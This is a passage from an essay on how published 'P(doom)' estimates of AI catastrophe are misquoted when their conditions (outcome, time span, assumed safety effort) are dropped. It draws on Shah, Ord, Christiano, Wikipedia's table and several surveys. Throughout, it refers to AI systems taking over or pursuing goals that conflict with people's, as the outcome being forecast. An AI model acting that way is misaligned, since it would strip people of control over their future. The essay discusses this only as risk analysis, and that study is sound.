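| Summary by AI Impacts | AI systems don't cause human extinction by working against people | Current longtermists |
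| Blog post by Bergal | AI systems are safe | Not specified |

AI could permanently take control of the future without killing anyone. Few people would then say that things had gone well, but the summary's wording includes this outcome in the 90%.

The blog post also doesn't specify whose intervention the estimate excludes. Bergal goes on to explain that Shah was optimistic largely because he believed AI researchers would correct safety problems as they came up. The 90% therefore already assumed a great deal of safety work and excluded only what longtermists might add. Without that explanation, a literal reader could take the estimate to mean that Shah expected AI to be safe even if nobody did anything about the danger.

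In the online discussion of the post, the programmer Wei Dai, who had been collecting estimates like this one, complained about the three wordings. If the 90% were right for all of them, the chance of extinction and the chance of things going badly in any way would both be 10%. Extinction would then account for every bad outcome, which Dai thought was much too strong. Dai hoped some organization would run a survey designed to make people's estimates comparable.

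Shah answered that the summary had the best wording of the three. He had been thinking only about cases where an AI system's goal conflicts with what people want, and AI Impacts had added a note about this to the transcript at his request. He attributed this focus partly to the condition in the question. When someone asks about a world without extra safety research, he tends to think of the problem that safety research is supposed to solve.

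He also told readers not to take the number too seriously. At another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%, though he doubted he would have said 70% or 99%.

Shah also gave a much more alarming number in the interview. He expected AI to improve gradually, but if it instead went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he thought the chance of doom would be 70% or perhaps more. He trusted this estimate even less than his others. Someone could quote either "90% safe" or "70% doom" from the same interview, and each would be misleading without its condition.

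### Comparing Shah with Ord

When Shah later compared his view with Toby Ord's, he put the risk at 1 in 10 if longtermists took no action, and supposed that their action might halve it. That gave him a forecast of 1 in 20, which he called "very made up", even more so than the 1 in 10.

Ord's forecast of the risk from unaligned AI this century was also 1 in 10, but it measures something different from Shah's estimate, which someone who saw only the two headline numbers would miss. Ord's number takes into account the work of longtermists, which Shah's leaves out. Ord's also allows for the chance that nobody develops AGI this century, and he put the risk at 1 in 5 if somebody does.

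| Shah's estimate | Ord's estimate | Ord's risk divided by Shah's |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, without action by longtermists | 10%, forecast | 1 |
| 10%, without action by longtermists | 20%, if AGI arrives this century | 2 |
| 5%, forecast | 20%, if AGI arrives this century | 4 |

Shah used the last comparison. He thought his own forecast would be only very slightly higher if AGI arrived this century, because people would have less time to prepare. The fourfold difference seemed small to him given how uncertain both numbers were, but comparing his 1 in 10 with Ord's 1 in 5 would give only a twofold difference.

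Shah then raised both of his estimates after thinking more about sudden jumps in AI ability. He added about 5 percentage points to the risk without longtermists and about 4 to his forecast, making them roughly 15% and 9%. The increase was nearly as large with longtermists as without them, so he apparently expected them to help much less if progress was sudden. The mismatched comparison now makes Shah look more pessimistic than Ord, at 15% against 10%. In the better comparison, 9% against 20%, his estimate is still less than half of Ord's.

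Even a careful comparison of estimates can mislead. Shah's estimate was far from Will MacAskill's, but when they talked it over, they found that they agreed about most things except how to combine them into one figure. Shah, who had said 90%, expected to have more in common with MacAskill than with a random safety researcher who gave the same number.

### Lists of P(doom) values

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, published in March 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander listed eight estimates to show how much people who worry about human extinction from AI disagree about its probability. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson estimated 2%, Christiano 10–20% and Yudkowsky above 90%. Karnofsky's estimate was 50%, but "on a somewhat related question".

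Alexander was right to flag that Karnofsky's 50% answers a different question, but he doesn't describe that question in his list. He may have had in mind Karnofsky's claim that disaster is more likely than not if developers make no specific attempt to prevent it. In that case, we could infer little from the 50% about Karnofsky's forecast, which could be much lower. Alexander's own estimate, 33%, is a forecast. His reasons for hope include the possibility that AI failures will frighten people into slowing down, so he has already taken some preventive action into account.

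Wikipedia's table of P(doom) values now covers about 40 people. The article warns that the predictions concern different outcomes, time spans and conditions, but the table puts them in a single column and leaves most of the details to footnotes. Only one footnote mentions whether a figure allows for what people will do about the danger. The entries below come from that table. Each is classified by what the person originally said, or marked as unclear where the table's notes give no details.

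| Person | P(doom) in the table | What the number refers to | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years, with responses included | Forecast |
| "15", founder of the voice-generation site 15.ai | Under 1% | Human extinction from AI by 2100, with intervention expected | Forecast |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute | 50% | The outcome if somebody creates superintelligence | Conditional on the technology; effort unclear |
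| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90% | AI takeover if transformative AI arrives very soon | Conditional, and not his own estimate |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | No details given | Unclear |

The strangest entry in the table is Karnofsky's, which presents a range of 10% to 90% as his own P(doom). The range comes from a 2022 post about what would happen if developers built transformative AI very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover in that situation below 10% or above 90%. He was saying which estimates he found overconfident, not giving his own.

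The founder of 15.ai gave a low estimate because "humanity will always find ways to intervene even as AI gets much more advanced". The gap between that estimate and Irving's 50% therefore doesn't show that Irving thinks superintelligence is at least 50 times as dangerous as the founder does. They may also disagree about whether anyone will build it and about what people will do to stop it from causing harm.

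Some entries also have the wrong date. The table dates Shane Legg's estimate of 5–50% to May 2025, when an editor looked it up, but it comes from a May 2011 interview. Legg co-founded DeepMind, so a reader could take this as his view after 15 years of running an AI company. If the estimate assumed some level of effort, it would have been the 2011 level.

Aaronson's estimate is 2% in Alexander's list and 5–50% in Wikipedia's table, which dates it October 2026. According to a footnote, the new range depends on the definition of doom and covers all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI is one of the causes. A wider definition would raise the number even if his views hadn't changed, though he may well have become more worried too.

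### Copies of copies

People who need a range of expert opinion often copy it from a list that was itself compiled from other lists. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table its compilers describe as an early draft that may contain errors, draws heavily on a database by Michael Aird. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) takes its figures from Wikipedia. It describes them as estimates of the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, although its footnote defines P(doom) more broadly, as the probability of existentially catastrophic outcomes. Any estimate that included permanent dystopia, or a human dictator with AI weapons, is therefore presented as an estimate of extinction from loss of control.

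The same paper gives a figure of 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Wikipedia's table now has two figures for him: above 50% as an "independent impression", and 10–20% "all-things-considered". The first is his view before allowing for disagreement from other well-informed people, and the second is his final estimate. In AI Impacts' summary, Shah's 90% was likewise his view "before taking into account other researchers' opinions". Neither of Hinton's labels shows how much effort he expects people to make.

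PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that people use different definitions and often don't specify a time span. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) copied estimates from this list in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They write that P(doom) typically refers to human extinction this century, then put figures from nine sources in one table, including Hinton's 50%. They also say Ord gave a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction by 2100, but his estimate was for existential catastrophe of any kind, not only extinction.

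Growiec and Prettner break P(doom) into steps, such as whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over and whether its goals conflict with ours. They choose illustrative probabilities for each step that multiply to roughly the published figure. To match Yudkowsky's 95%, they assume that transformative AI has a 95% chance of arriving and that doom is certain if it does. They name this scenario after his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

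A conditional claim becomes a forecast only when someone supplies a probability for its condition. The book's thesis is that doom is certain if anyone builds superintelligence, but somebody else has to supply the 95% chance that anyone does. With a 50% chance instead, the same thesis would give a P(doom) of 50%. Growiec and Prettner make clear that the probabilities of the steps are their own and shouldn't be attributed to Yudkowsky. Their main result, that even a small risk justifies large spending on safety, doesn't depend on whose P(doom) is right. But a reader who takes only the table from the paper will treat it as a set of forecasts, though several of the people listed may never have made one.

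### What surveys ask

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking everyone the same question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One group estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another answered the same question with "within the next 100 years" added. A third estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause these outcomes.

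None of the three questions specifies how much effort goes into safety. The natural reading is that respondents should predict what will happen, including whatever governments and companies do. But a respondent who took "future AI advances" as given might have imagined those advances without any new laws or safety methods. The answers don't show which respondents did this. The share of respondents who put the risk above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the questions, so modest changes in wording seem to matter.

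| Survey | Outcome | Does the question fix a level of effort? | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 (1,321 answers) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No | 5% | 16.2% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 (655 answers) | The same, within 100 years | No | 5% | 14.4% |
| Bensinger, 2021 (44 answers) | Future drastically worse because of too little technical safety research | Only for an imaginary world used as a comparison | 20% | about 30% |
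| Bensinger, 2021 (44 answers) | Future drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | No | 30% | about 40% |
| Harvard event, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Perhaps, through the word "unimpeded" | between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |

Rob Bensinger's first question in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* depends on how much technical safety research would be "enough". To explain the term, he asked respondents to compare the real future with one where humanity makes a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone builds AGI.

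Bensinger's question compares what will happen with what would happen if people did far more than they really will, whereas most counterfactual claims about AI are about people doing less. It therefore measures how much we should expect to lose by falling short of an enormous effort, which differs from both the forecast and the risk of doing nothing. Someone who thought AI would destroy humanity no matter how much research people did should have answered close to 0%.

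Respondents interpreted the comparison differently. One said the answer depended on whether the ten thousand researchers would build the AI themselves or hand a blueprint to somebody who might ignore it. Another pictured research going "much better" rather than ideally. A third reasoned that such a massive project might also solve problems of international cooperation, and so included some of the risk from nuclear war and climate change. A fourth asked which two worlds the second question compared. Answers to the first question ranged from about 2% to 98%, and some of that range must come from these differences in interpretation.

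Other people leave all of this out when they quote the result. PauseAI's list has an entry for "AI Safety Researchers" and notes that it is the mean from 44 of them in 2021. Alexander's list puts the average person working on alignment at about 30%, which matches the mean answer to Bensinger's first question and probably comes from it. In a list about human extinction, the figure looks like a forecast of extinction. But one of Bensinger's respondents complained that the question's phrase "drastically less than it could have been" could describe a future that is far better than the present but could have been better still.

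Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed a similar group the summer before Bensinger did, and 75 of 135 researchers replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, without requiring that too little research be the cause. This outcome should be more likely than Bensinger's because it includes catastrophes with other causes, but the median answer was 10% and the mean 23%, both lower than for either of Bensinger's questions. The results don't contradict each other, since the two surveys reached different people and defined catastrophe differently. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat either result as accurate to within a factor of two about what safety researchers think.

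*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closer to fixing a baseline. It reports a Harvard audience's answers to the question from Grace's survey, with a parenthesis about AI advances being "unimpeded". Before the event the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers. "Unimpeded" presumably means that no law or pause holds the advances back, which makes the counterfactual reading more likely. It is less clear whether ordinary safety research counts as an impediment.

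The word "unimpeded" may not be the only reason for the higher number. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, they chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys. The researchers list all of these as likely causes. To measure the effect of "unimpeded" alone, someone would have to include the word in the question for a random half of the same audience.

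### Where the condition goes

When Shah said "90%, maybe", he didn't repeat the condition, because Bergal had just put it in the question. So even a word-for-word quotation of his answer would leave out the condition. The same happens when anyone answers an interviewer's conditional question with a single number.

The term "P(doom)" makes this worse. Isaac King complains in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that it doesn't specify the event, the time span or the conditions. King says the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the chance that AI ever kills us, while other people use it for dangers such as nuclear war. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* had seen people give a P(doom) of about 45% when they put extinction at 20% and AI takeover at 50%. A casual listener would probably take the 45% as the chance that everyone dies.

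Some researchers refuse to give estimates. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, told an interviewer that he wasn't very confident in his answer, and that the habit of asking for quick guesses makes them seem more important than they are. Others think refusing goes too far. One commenter in the same discussion said it would be crazy to talk about the risk of AI takeover without ever estimating it. That seems right, since the problem starts when people quote estimates without their conditions, and someone who refuses to give an estimate usually doesn't state the conditions either.

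The word "default" makes a dropped condition hard to notice. Suppose a journalist shortens Bergal's question and reports that Shah gave a 90% chance of things going well "by default". The journalist may think those two words are enough to convey the condition, but a reader can take them to mean "in the normal course of events" and read the estimate as a forecast.

People also differ in how much effort to fix problems they include in the default. Shah and his interviewers discussed reasons why AI would be fine "by default", and he relied most on the expectation that AI researchers would fix problems as they appeared. Karnofsky uses "by default" for a world where developers make no specific attempt to fix them. AI could therefore be safe by Shah's default and disastrous by Karnofsky's, even if the two agreed about how AI works.

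Even when an estimate is rough, dropping its condition can matter more than the roughness. Shah might have given a risk anywhere from 5% to 20% on a different day, which is a wider range than the gap between his estimates with and without longtermists. For him, dropping the condition matters less than the roughness of the number, but he was leaving out only one group. Christiano's estimate was 15% with realistic efforts and 80–90% with none at all and no time limit, so in his case the condition matters far more than the roughness.

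### Errors in both directions

People who hear a conditional estimate as a forecast can mistake a warning for fatalism. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if there is no aggressive policy response. Quoted without that condition, the estimate sounds like a prediction that humanity has less than a 10% chance of survival whatever it does, and a listener might reasonably decide that acting is pointless. But MIRI is asking for a policy response because it thinks one could change the outcome.

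The opposite error makes the danger look too small. According to a note in PauseAI's list, "the remaining 60%" for its founder, Joep Meindertsma, consists largely of "we can pause". His P(doom) is therefore 40%, which someone might take to mean that AI development will probably turn out fine if we let it continue. But if "largely" means more than half, a pause accounts for more than 30 of the 60 points. That leaves fewer than 70 points for futures without a pause, and 40 of those points end in doom. Assuming that the futures with a pause would otherwise be no safer than the rest, the risk without one is more than 57%. If a pause accounts for 50 of the 60 points, the risk is at least 80%.

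The same error would be worse with the estimate from the founder of 15.ai. A legislator who reads "under 1%" might conclude that intervention is unnecessary, although the number is that low only because the founder expects people to intervene. If enough legislators reasoned this way, the estimate would stop being true.

Both errors can happen in one argument, as when a campaigner quotes Meindertsma's 40% to show that AI is dangerous and an opponent answers with Shah's "90% safe". Meindertsma's figure includes a good chance of a pause, while Shah's leaves out longtermists' efforts but assumes that AI researchers keep fixing problems. The audience will probably conclude that Meindertsma thinks the risk is four times as high as Shah does, but it can't tell how far apart they are without estimates from both for the same future.

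### What a quoted estimate has to state

Christiano has given 50% as an answer to two different questions, so anyone who writes "Christiano: 50%" could mean either. The 50% in Wikipedia's table comes from a post of April 2023. The other is his rough guess at the chance that AI built by humans takes over if nobody tries to avoid it.

| What the reader needs to know | The 50% in the table | The other 50% |
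|---|---|---|
| What happens? | Humanity has "irreversibly messed up" its future, in any way | AI systems that humans build take over |
| By when? | Within ten years of building powerful AI | No date given |
| What has to exist first? | Powerful AI | AI able to take over |
| What are people doing about it? | Their best, realistically | Nothing to avoid takeover |
| How firm is the number? | To "0.5 significant figures" | Could be 33% or 66% on another day |

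In the same post, Christiano puts human extinction and AI takeover at about 20% each, and the two overlap, so much of the 50% must come from other ways of ruining the future. Reporting the 50% as the chance that AI kills everyone would more than double his estimate of extinction. Reporting it as the risk if nobody acts would also be wrong, because he was allowing for people's efforts to reduce the risk.

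A list of estimates could have separate columns for the event, the date and the assumed effort to prevent it. In prose, one sentence can usually include all three: "In April 2023, Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI, even with people trying to prevent it."
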